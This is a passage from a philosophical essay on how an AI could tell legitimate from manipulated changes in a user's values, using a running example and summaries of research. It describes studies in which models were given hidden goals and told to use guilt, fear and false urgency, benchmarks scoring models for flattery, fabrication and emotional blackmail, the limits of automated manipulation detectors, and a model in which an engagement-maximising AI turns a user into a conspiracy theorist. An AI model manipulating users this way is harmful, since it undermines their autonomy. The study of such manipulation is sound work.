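The repair also allows too many changes of value. Mara freely installed the video app and kept opening it. She probably turned to the companion chatbot freely too, since she was lonely and wanted to talk about her father. If freely seeking an experience is enough, the AI would have to accept how both the app and the chatbot changed her values.

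One could reply that she sought entertainment from the app and comfort from the chatbot, not a new attitude to forests. But if a change of values is legitimate only when she sought it, a month in the forest would qualify only if she had gone there hoping to love it. If she must know beforehand what the experience will do to her, Paul's argument implies that hardly any transformative experience would meet the requirement.

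The rule could instead exclude experiences that someone else designed to change her. That would exclude the chatbot case if the developers had meant the chatbot to promote forests, but not if it had learned the tactic by itself. It would also exclude the music class, which a teacher designs so that students will come to love music.

The AI could apply the repaired rule fairly easily, since it can often find out whether Mara booked a trip or installed an app, and it wouldn't need to decide whether forests matter more than relief. But an influencer who knew the rule could satisfy it by advertising a free forest retreat, waiting for Mara to apply, and then surrounding her with people who praised her whenever she said what the influencer wanted to hear.

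Mara would find it harder to come away unmoved from such a retreat than from the month in the forest, where she could have been bored and gone home early. Her friend's argument could have failed too, because she heard the best case against it. The campaigner left out the facts most likely to put her off, and the chatbot made turning away from forests feel like losing her father again. Asking whether she had a real chance to end up unconvinced would therefore sort these four histories better than asking whether anyone gave her an argument. But that chance comes in degrees, and even the most scrupulous friend makes some conclusions easier to reach than others.

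## Graded definitions and attempts to measure manipulation

Mara's chance of ending up unconvinced comes in degrees, and perhaps manipulation does too. Bypassing, secrecy, pressure, mistakes and carelessness each fit some of her histories, but none of them defines all manipulation. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no feature common to every case and no sharp boundary.

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connects the word with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and hindering deliberation. No single feature is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative. Nobody can say exactly which combinations of features are enough, so the word is vague in a further way than "tall", where the only uncertainty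 is how many centimetres are enough.

### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen, who has criticised most of the rival definitions, offers the most developed theory of this kind. In *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Instances of such a concept resemble each other as members of a family do, without all sharing one trait, and an instance with more of the relevant features is more typical. Cohen lists ten:

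1. the kind of intention the influencer has
2. how intense that intention is
3. getting into the target's head
4. exploiting a psychological vulnerability
5. bypassing or subverting rational control
6. lack of transparency
7. the effect on the target
8. whether the influencer acts for their own sake
9. making the target a pawn in a grand plan
10. how little influence people would normally expect in the situation

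Several rival theories reappear in this list as single features. A metaphor connects them. According to Cohen, we see an influence as manipulation when we see it as operating a person like a machine. The features can vary by degree and combine in many ways, and at some point an ordinary influence starts to look like manipulation.

Some of Cohen's examples have some features of manipulation but not others. A grumpy man who wants to avoid a conversation falsely tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market. Cohen thinks he deceives the stranger but doesn't manipulate him, since he makes no attempt to work on the stranger's mind. Someone else asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". Research found that this empty reason works as well as a real one, and Cohen calls it manipulative even though it is true. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice,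 but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plan to follow the same advice. Cohen thinks he manipulates her, even though he gives her a good reason and wants what is best for her.

The theory explains why careful people disagree about the campaigner and the video feed, which have some of the features but not others. It is less clear how an AI could use the theory, because Cohen holds that perception, not a formula, determines which combinations of features count as manipulation. Mara's AI would have to share that perception or learn it from people's judgements, and learning it would be difficult if those judgements conflicted.

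### Scoring the relatives and the video feed

One could still try to turn the list into a score. In the table below, a feature scores 1 if clearly present, ½ if partly present or doubtful, and 0 if absent. The scoring is not Cohen's, and some entries are debatable.

| Feature | Relatives' nagging | Video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | 1: they use her affection as a lever | ½: the company works on viewers' habits, but not to change their values |
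| Intensity of intention | 1: they keep at it | ½: strong about watch time, absent about forests |
| Getting into her head | ½: they know what she fears, but need little skill to use it | 1: the system learns her tastes from what she watches |
| Exploiting vulnerability | ½: needing affection may not be a weakness | ½: the feed may exploit a habit she dislikes |
| Bypassing or subverting control | ½: she decided to give in, but not to agree | ½: repetition may have done some of the work |
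| Lack of transparency | 0: they say what they want | 1: she can't tell why each film appears |
| Unwanted effect | ½: unwelcome by her old values, welcome by her new ones | ½: the same |
| For the influencer's sake | ½: they want their own way, but may also care about forests | 1: watch time earns the company money |
| Pawn in a grand plan | 0: they have no larger plan | ½: her attention serves the company's business |
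| Low expectation of influence | ½: families nag, but threats to withdraw affection are less usual | ½: she expected films, not new values |
| **Total** | **5** | **6½** |

The feed scores higher, although the relatives are a clear case of manipulation and the feed is a disputed one. If the AI set its threshold at 6, it would distrust the feed's influence and accept the relatives'. Tripling the weight of the two rows about intention would reverse the order, with the relatives at 9 and the feed at 8½.

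Cohen could object that adding up points misses the idea of a perceived whole, and that a threat to stop loving someone can dominate that whole. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't justify the score. If we adjust the weights until the relatives score higher, we are using the score to restate a judgment we had already made.

The list also inherits problems from the accounts it combines, such as the need to know the influencer's aims and to choose between Mara's old and new values. But a score based on many features is harder to evade than a test based on one. An influencer who stopped hiding things would score lower on secrecy but could still score highly on the other features.

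### A definition for a purpose

Other philosophers think we can often do without a definition of manipulation, whether or not one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them pragmatic non-definitionalists, as opposed to principled ones such as Ackerman and Cohen. Anne Barnhill suggests that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompts the accusation of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert similarly argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it.

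In *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein doubts that a single definition will cover everything, and he offers definitions meant to capture important cases while leaving room for others. His examples include a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 of compulsory fees, and a father who urges his adult child to visit by recalling how hard it was to raise him and hinting that he may not live much longer. Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation. An approximate definition is enough for that, because legislators can ban hidden fees without deciding whether the father's appeal counts as manipulation.

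Barnhill's approach would let Mara's AI avoid the word "manipulation". It could tell her that her relatives had threatened to withdraw their affection, or that the campaigner had left out earthquakes, and discuss whether that mattered. This is probably more useful to her than a score of 6½. But the AI has to decide what to do with every instruction Mara gives it, whereas legislators can leave the difficult cases alone. If the feed was halfway manipulative, the AI can't respond by spending half the money unless someone has already decided that this is the right response to a doubtful case.

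### The Google DeepMind experiments

Researchers who measure manipulation also need a workable definition of it. In a March 2026 study, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour. They defined manipulation as the harmful kind that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Unlike the EU's AI Act, they counted the attempt itself as a harm even if it changed nothing. They therefore measured how often a model tried to manipulate people separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

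They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India, with 10,101 participants in total. Each participant gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it using manipulative cues.
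- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Control: participants talked to no AI and turned over cards that also argued for one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake real bonus money on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

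The study counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the opposite side from the model or cards crossed the midpoint of the scale. It counted a belief as strengthened if someone who already agreed, or was neutral, moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below come from the study's counts of participants.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
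|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: sought advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
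| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: sought advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, where people who already leaned towards the view it promoted were nearly three times as likely to strengthen that view under explicit steering as after reading the cards. Its effects on behaviour were smaller. Petition signing and staking a bonus rose by more than chance would explain, but donations, requests for advice and supplement trials did not. In health, the model under non-explicit steering was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. This may be partly because the cards were good, as they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

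Results also differed by country, with India differing from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to act. A measure that works in one country may therefore mislead in another, and changes in belief do not reliably predict changes in behaviour.

### Why more cues did not move more people

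Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues to count: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model, used as a judge, checked every response from the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

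The explicitly steered model used cues in more than three times as many responses, yet it flipped 49% of its opponents' beliefs, compared with 46% in the other AI condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions either. In finance and health, where the researchers did not count cues, explicit steering had a significantly larger effect in three of eight comparisons.

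A likely explanation is that in both conditions the model could also persuade people by giving them facts and answering their doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying information was the most effective strategy they tested. If most of the persuasion came from arguments and information, a few extra guilt trips would make little difference, and they might even have replaced something more convincing.

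The cues also seem to have had opposing effects. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour in the way the model promoted. Conversations that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to change their beliefs. A total that counts all of these cues equally could therefore show no relationship to such changes even if every cue had some effect.

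But these correlations don't show what effect any cue had. The model may have used guilt more often when someone was already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little. To measure the effect of each cue, researchers would have to assign cues at random, but Akbulut and colleagues randomised only the model's general instructions. They also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

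### Two other ways of scoring conversations

A second experiment with real people supports the finding that signs of manipulation are a poor guide to its effects. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United Kingdom and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness, investing and privacy. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making the person more dependent on it, or meant to benefit people. In some it also tailored its replies to the person's background.

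The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or assessing persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. However, Shen and colleagues measured the size of the movement regardless of direction, so a person who moved away from the model's position counted the same as one who moved toward it. A useful method might therefore look worse on this test than it is, though strong manipulation should still move people one way or the other.

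Language models did better when asked to predict the change in belief directly. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't identify manipulation, because good advice changes beliefs too.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated users, seems to give a very different result. It tests each of 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension investment. GPT-4o played the user in every conversation and also judged the tested model, scoring it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being one of the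 most capable models tested, so capability alone doesn't determine how much a model manipulates.

In this study, the total manipulation score had a correlation of −0.89 with the simulated user's resistance, but this figure may overstate how reliably manipulation works on a real person. Yue and colleagues calculated it after averaging the results for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, which reduced 13,000 conversations to 65 data points. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual conversations, which an AI has to deal with when it considers one person. A language model playing a vulnerable person may also give in to an obvious tactic because that is how such scenes usually go, whereas a real person might leave the conversation.

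The individual strategies also differed greatly in how they related to resistance. Each extra point for faking authority was associated with a drop in resistance nearly four times as large as the drop for each extra point for encouraging dependence. Obfuscation had almost no relation to resistance, and "strategic sandbagging", a kind of feigned weakness or concession, was associated with more of it. The total score still gives every strategy the same weight, which was also a problem when scoring Mara's relatives and the feed.

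It is also somewhat unclear what the judge was detecting. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for dependence and emotional blackmail fell, but those for obfuscation and sandbagging rose. They suggest that the increase may reflect cautious phrasing. If so, an AI could score as more manipulative for carefully qualifying its advice.

### Who labels the examples

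A detector can be no more reliable than the labels researchers check it against. Akbulut and colleagues first tested their judge on clear examples, each labelled by two to five university professors who study influence. The judge agreed with the professors 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the responses that contained a cue, and 92.8% of the responses it flagged contained one.

They then gave the AI judge a harder set, made up largely of borderline cases that an earlier version had flagged. Two people labelled each response, and the judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time. In a small follow-up, experts labelled some of these cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with laypeople was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

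Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulative cues than laypeople have. This is weak evidence, because 0.15 is also low and the sample was small. Yue and colleagues had 14 trained annotators score 1,680 conversations, with two annotators per conversation, but people who follow the same guidelines may agree even where the guidelines are wrong.

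High agreement on clear cases and low agreement on borderline ones fits Cohen's view that manipulation has no sharp boundary. The definitions of the cues could also explain this pattern. The DeepMind study defines an appeal to fear as stirring up "excessive" emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger, and its definition of maligning an out-group includes blaming people "unfairly". Labellers can't tell from the text alone whether these words apply. If a friend told Mara that loggers would destroy a forest within a year, the AI would have to determine whether that was true before calling the urgency false. Calling her fear excessive would again require a view about what forests are worth.

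The eight cues would also miss some of the influences on Mara. The relatives' messages would probably score for guilt and pressure to conform, but the campaigner's true facts might contain no cue, and the chatbot could mention her father gently without making her feel guilty. The feed sent her films rather than arguments. Sunstein describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts. A detector that read each post separately would have found nothing wrong, because the influence came from how the posts were selected.

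### Setting a threshold

Suppose Mara's AI used a judge as accurate as Google DeepMind's was on the clear examples. The published figures imply that DeepMind's judge wrongly flagged just under 5% of the responses that contained no cue. Most of Mara's messages are probably innocent, so even at that rate false alarms could outnumber correct ones. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were manipulative, the judge would catch about 94 of them and also flag about 450 harmless ones, so more than four out of five alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more manipulation, and borderline messages would make both kinds of error more common.

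The right threshold for the AI depends on how bad each error is, so no measurement can determine it. If wrongly following a manipulated value were twice as bad as wrongly distrusting a genuine one, the AI should distrust the value once the probability of manipulation passed one third. At one third, the expected losses are equal because the worse error is twice as bad but half as likely. But a manipulation score is not a probability, and to convert it into one, researchers would need reliable labels for cases like Mara's, which are the cases people disagree about. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, so even a very high score might not be evidence that either error was serious.

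Weighing the harm of different errors raises the question of neutrality again. An AI that thought relief mattered more than forests would consider it worse to wrongly trust a change towards forests, and would set a lower threshold for distrusting one. To avoid this, somebody would have to fix the threshold before knowing which way Mara's values were going to change, and apply it equally in both directions. Mara is the obvious person to ask where the threshold should be, but she would have to be asked before her values start to change.

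### What caused the change

Even if someone did use manipulative cues on Mara, that wouldn't establish that the cues changed her mind. In the policy experiments, 49 out of every 100 people who disagreed with a model explicitly instructed to use such cues changed sides, compared with 46 when the model had no such instruction and 31 when people only read the cards. So most of those who changed sides after a conversation that used guilt and fear might well have done so after one that relied on them less.

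These averages can't show which people the cues affected. The extra cues may have won over ten people in every 100 and put off seven others, or they may have made no difference to anyone. Akbulut and colleagues could at least compare similar groups under different conditions, but Mara's AI has no comparison group.

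## What a record of changed preferences can and cannot show

Mara's AI has no comparison group, but it has a long record of what she has asked for and approved. From this record it could estimate how she judged things before and after her values changed. Even if the pattern shows that she is more satisfied now than she ever was before, it doesn't show whether the change was legitimate, because very different histories can leave the same pattern.

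### A model in which the AI can change the person

Developers usually train AI systems to do well by a fixed standard, as if people's preferences never changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model has four parts:

- States: the circumstances outside the person, such as what is on their screen.
- Actions: what the AI can do at each step, including nothing.
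- Standards: the different ways in which the person might judge things. Each standard gives a number of points, or reward, to each action in each state.
- A transition rule: the probability of each possible next state and next standard, given the current state, the current standard and the AI's action.

The transition rule covers standards as well as states, so the AI's actions can change how the person will judge its later actions. Current methods of learning preferences from behaviour can't reliably separate values from moods and beliefs, so a standard reflects all three.

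In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it doesn't, he returns to his original outlook or keeps it. By Bob's original standard, each step is worth 10 points if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories, even if he already believes them. By his altered standard, each step is worth 100 if he sees them and −100 if he is left alone.

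Suppose the system maximises reward as Bob feels it at each moment. His original self scores the first exposure at −100 points, and his altered self scores each later one at +100. Over *n* steps, constant exposure therefore yields 100(*n* − 1) − 100 points, while leaving him alone yields 10*n*.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Expose him every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
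| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead will leave Bob alone, but one that plans three or more steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences at the time.

They also prove a more general result for settings with two standards and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, however much reward is lost at first.

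Even if the numbers are right, the argument that the system ought to convert Bob because he ends up with more of what he wants assumes that we can add up points awarded by different selves. Bob's original self might try to prevent the exposure by rating it at −10,000 instead of −100. His altered self could then raise its own ratings to make the exposure worthwhile again, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

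### Influence as a departure from what would have happened

Carroll and colleagues decide whether an AI has influenced someone by comparing how the person's standards develop with how they would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. Any difference counts as influence, even if it is a by-product. A system that chose its actions at random would influence people if those actions changed them. By this definition, the video feed influenced Mara if she would not have come to care about forests without it, even though nobody intended that.

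It can be hard to say what doing nothing would mean. A recommendation system, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that the default they chose in an example about clickbait is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for teaching software, the right comparison might be with a human tutor.

Even with a clear baseline, the definition only establishes whether something changed her, not whether it did so legitimately. Her friend's argument and the month in the forest presumably changed her too, so they also count as influences.

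### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best by every standard the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous. Over three steps, leaving him alone is worth 30 points by his original standard, and exposing him every time is worth −300. By his altered standard, leaving him alone is worth −300 and exposing him every time is worth 300.

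They then tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 points and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energised her, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

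Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the numbers can't do both, because it would have the system convert Bob if it had the trainer nudge Diana. So even if each story has a correct answer, the pattern of old and new preferences is not enough to identify it.

The example is open to dispute. Perhaps the trainer should respect Diana's wish to rest, which would make the answer the same in both stories. Her tiredness is also a mood, and getting over it is hardly a change of values. But other stories would fit the same numbers. A teacher might press a bored pupil to read poetry until the pupil loves it and is grateful for the pressure. The right answer probably isn't the same in every such story.

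In all six of Mara's histories, she used to put disaster relief first, now puts forests first, and would reject her old priorities. An AI given only her preferences before and after the change would have to give the same verdict on her friend and on the chatbot that exploited her grief.

I think the model leaves out something important about how the change happened and that we should add it, but the model has little room for it. Only the AI chooses actions, so anything Bob or Diana does to encourage or resist the change is contained in the transition rule and not shown separately. Their standards rate the AI's actions but don't directly rate the move from one standard to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people rate such moves might help capture legitimacy and autonomy.

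### Changes that may only be noise

A further problem with real records is that people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described the patients by eight features, such as how many years of life each would gain and how many violent crimes each had committed. The main results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session.

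On average, people changed their answer to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to consider fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on people's choices made more errors when predicting the choices of less consistent people.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes in preference that come from reflection but ignore those caused by tiredness or wandering attention. They conclude that choices alone are poor evidence of how and why people's preferences change. A survey participant who stops considering a patient's criminal record may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may just want to finish the survey.

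Mara's change is probably not noise, since she would stand by it in private and it has lasted.

### Judging by the earlier self

If the pattern of preferences doesn't settle the matter, the AI might still choose one of Mara's standards and judge everything by it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which standards count and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

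Judging by the person's initial standard protects Bob if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. If he already is one, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stopped believing them, it would convert him again. Similarly, Mara's AI would keep funding disaster relief whatever her friend said, because it learned her values before she changed.

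The initial standard doesn't even reliably prevent the AI from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it until his AI encourages him. He then becomes a poet and hates it. An AI that judges by his initial standard will keep him writing, although he now rates every step of this life at −10.

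An assistant anchored to a user's past values could also hold the user back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this mathematically. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α towards the assistant's picture and a fraction *w* towards the values that best suit the user's changing circumstances. The model also includes the influence of other people and random exploration.

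If we leave out those last two influences and let circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, the equations imply that the user's values end up trailing behind circumstances by

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the gap would be only *v*/*w*. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, for example, the assistant triples the gap. The gap is larger when the assistant has more influence or learns more slowly. The user might not notice, because in this model people use an assistant more when it matches their own values, even if both are out of date.

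Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an assistant should adapt to the people it serves. Their model can't show that Mara's new values are better, because it assumes that some values suit her circumstances best, and nobody has established whether those values favour forests or relief. But it shows that judging by her old values may not be neutral, because an AI that does so could gradually draw her back to them if she relies on it for information and advice.

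### Judging by the later self or by every self

Judging by the final standard has the opposite fault, since it gives the AI a reason to change the person. Even if the AI acts only once, exposing Bob is worth 100 points by the standard he has afterwards, and leaving him alone is worth 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings has a similar weakness, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Mara's final self approves of all six histories, so we can't use her approval to distinguish between them.

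A third option is to use the standards that the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. These natural standards protect Bob and allow him to change in ways that don't depend on the system. But they don't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if his AI had done nothing. Under them, the AI also gets no credit for helping someone develop in a way they would not have managed alone. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

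If the AI extended this approach to other people's influence, it would ask what Mara would have valued if her friend had said nothing, or if Mara had never gone to the forest. In either case she would probably still put relief first, so the AI would reject two clearly legitimate changes.

The most cautious option is to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other policy beats by one standard without doing worse by another. This rule could allow a tutor to teach a pupil something the pupil would be glad to know under any standard. But it rules out both exposing Bob and nudging Diana. In Mara's case, it rules out moving any money from relief to forests, because that would be worse by her old values. A standard that someone could acquire only through brainwashing by the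 AI could also block an action, because the rule counts every standard the AI could bring about.

Kanwal and Tran think following this rule would often mean doing nothing. They propose allowing an AI to influence people within limits. The AI should not change people's preferences too much or too fast compared with a chosen baseline, or increase the factual errors behind those preferences. Looking back, the person should endorse what happened. When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve their options, and it should avoid setting their short-term wants too strongly against their deeper commitments.

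Some of these limits would help in Mara's case. The limit on factual errors could rule out the campaigner's influence if the facts he selected left her with false beliefs. But a speed limit would restrict one month in the forest more than many months of videos. Mara would also endorse every history when looking back. The proposal's main advantage is that it makes the necessary choices explicit, but Kanwal and Tran don't say how to measure a change in preferences or how large a change to allow.

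### Three people who come to love jazz

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann suggests judging whether a change is legitimate by how far the person directed it and how far they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it while it was happening.

Ammann illustrates this with three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommendation system fills their screen with jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it.

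Daniel's change seems legitimate because he pursued it and could have given up at any time. Elsa's seems illegitimate even if she joined freely, because the cult's methods undermined her control over what happened next. Ammann considers Finley's case ambiguous. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing, but it interfered with Finley's control much less than the cult did with Elsa's.

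This criterion explains why it can be wrong to prevent a change as well as to cause one. Ammann describes how explicit measures of value can narrow people's attention. Grades, for example, can distract students from curiosity and wisdom, which grades measure poorly. If Mara's AI had summarised her values as lives saved per dollar, it might have filtered out everything that could have interested her in forests. Nobody would have manipulated her, but she would have had less chance to discover what else she cared about.

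### How much control Mara had

Mara's friend may have started the conversation, but Mara had weeks to think and could have rejected the conclusion or dropped the subject. She could also have left the forest on any day of the month. Both changes meet the criterion for legitimacy, at least if it doesn't require her to have sought a new value. Unlike Daniel, she may never have suspected that she was missing anything. Being able to stop therefore seems more important than having set out to change.

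The relatives made it so that she would be worse off if she stopped. The chatbot went further, because it became harder to resist the longer she talked to it, which reduced the control she needed for the change to be her own.

The video feed case is about as ambiguous as Finley's. Mara could have deleted the app, but she didn't know it was changing her values, so she had little reason to. The campaigner's case is ambiguous in another way. She could have stopped listening to him whenever she liked, but she couldn't correct for facts she didn't know he had left out. So the criterion needs to include some knowledge of what is happening as well as the freedom to stop.

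These verdicts are sensible and allow for degrees. But people often change without directing the process or noticing it. One reader objected to Ammann that we routinely absorb the values of groups we join, and that this is usually fine. The criterion can accommodate this if new members remain free to disagree or leave, though they may lose a lot by leaving a close-knit group even when nobody threatens them.

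### Changes that cannot be undone

Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might sensibly decide to cross and be glad afterwards, even though they couldn't have turned back. Parenthood is a bit like this, since people can't try it for a month and then return to their former lives.

Ammann found this objection somewhat persuasive but replied that using legitimacy as a test means giving up some good changes to avoid much worse ones. For example, pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful would fail the test unless people had some way to back out.

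This seems too strict for parents, who may have thought about their decision for years. When a change can't be undone, it seems more reasonable to ask how much control the person had before the point of no return. Even then they may not fully understand what they are choosing, as L. A. Paul argues about transformative experiences.

The criterion also has to handle changes that nobody chooses. If a flood had stranded Mara in the forest, she could not have avoided the experience or cut it short. But she could still have decided that forests were damp and dull, and nobody would have tried to stop her. The criterion gives the right answer if we apply it to her control over what she concluded, rather than over whether she stayed. Elsa had much less control over her conclusions, even if the cult never locked its doors.

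### People who no longer want to turn back

Asking whether Mara could go back to disaster relief now is a poor test of control, because the answer is the same in all six histories. She could do so tomorrow by sending the AI one message, but she doesn't because she no longer wants to. Any successful change of values removes much of the motive for reversing it.

Being free to stop at every step doesn't fully solve this problem. In an example from one of Ammann's readers, taking a pill earns someone $1 million but makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so they could take a hundred while remaining free to stop at any point. They could sign a contract beforehand limiting how many they may take, but their later self might object that it no longer represents what they want. Ammann's criterion doesn't determine whether the earlier or later self should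 prevail.

The pill example also shows that someone can control each choice while losing control of the whole process. To direct the process, they would need to see where it was leading while they still cared about avoiding that outcome. If someone had told Mara in the first week that the feed would make her put forests above relief, she might have kept using it. But if she would have deleted the app, she had less control than her freedom to close it each evening suggests.

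Her present feelings are a poor substitute for this information. When Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted value judgements in conversations with Claude, their instructions excluded "genuine moral learning", which they defined as a user reflecting on the AI's perspective, integrating it thoughtfully and feeling that the new view authentically represents their values. The first two conditions fit Ammann's criterion well. But people an AI has manipulated may also feel that the new view is their own, and may have spent a long time reflecting on reasons the AI selected. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI together with institutions, lists how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

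### Evidence of control

Mara's AI can't measure how much control she had over the change by comparing her old and new preferences, but other records may help. Messages and calendars could show whether she had time away from whoever was influencing her, whether she still talked to people who favoured relief, and what happened when she said no. If the chatbot changed the subject when she asked it to, she had more control than if it expressed sadness or brought up her father again. But even a complete transcript wouldn't show how hard she found it to resist.

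The criterion is fairly neutral, because the AI can ask these questions without deciding what forests are worth. It is less neutral when the only obstacle to stopping is how strongly she feels, since a strong feeling may be either devotion or compulsion. If the AI calls an attachment to forests devotion and an attachment to phone videos compulsion merely because it thinks forests are more worthwhile, it is judging the value again. It would do better to ask whether she had tried to stop and failed, or had wished she wanted it less.

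An influencer who knew the criterion would offer Mara many ways out that she was unlikely to use. A chatbot could ask every week whether she wanted to stop talking about forests, but choose a moment when she was sure to say no. An app could have a large button for resetting its recommendations, but relearn her tastes within days. It would be much harder for a chatbot to wear her down if it had to stop whenever she asked and stay off the subject until she raised it.

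## What an AI may conclude and do if it suspects manipulation

Suppose Mara did ask the chatbot to stop talking about forests, and it started talking about her father instead. Her AI has the log, good grounds for suspicion, and an instruction from Mara to buy forests. Before it could give that instruction less weight because of the log, three things would have to be true:

1. The chatbot manipulated Mara.
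2. The manipulation produced her new value.
3. A value with that origin should carry less weight.

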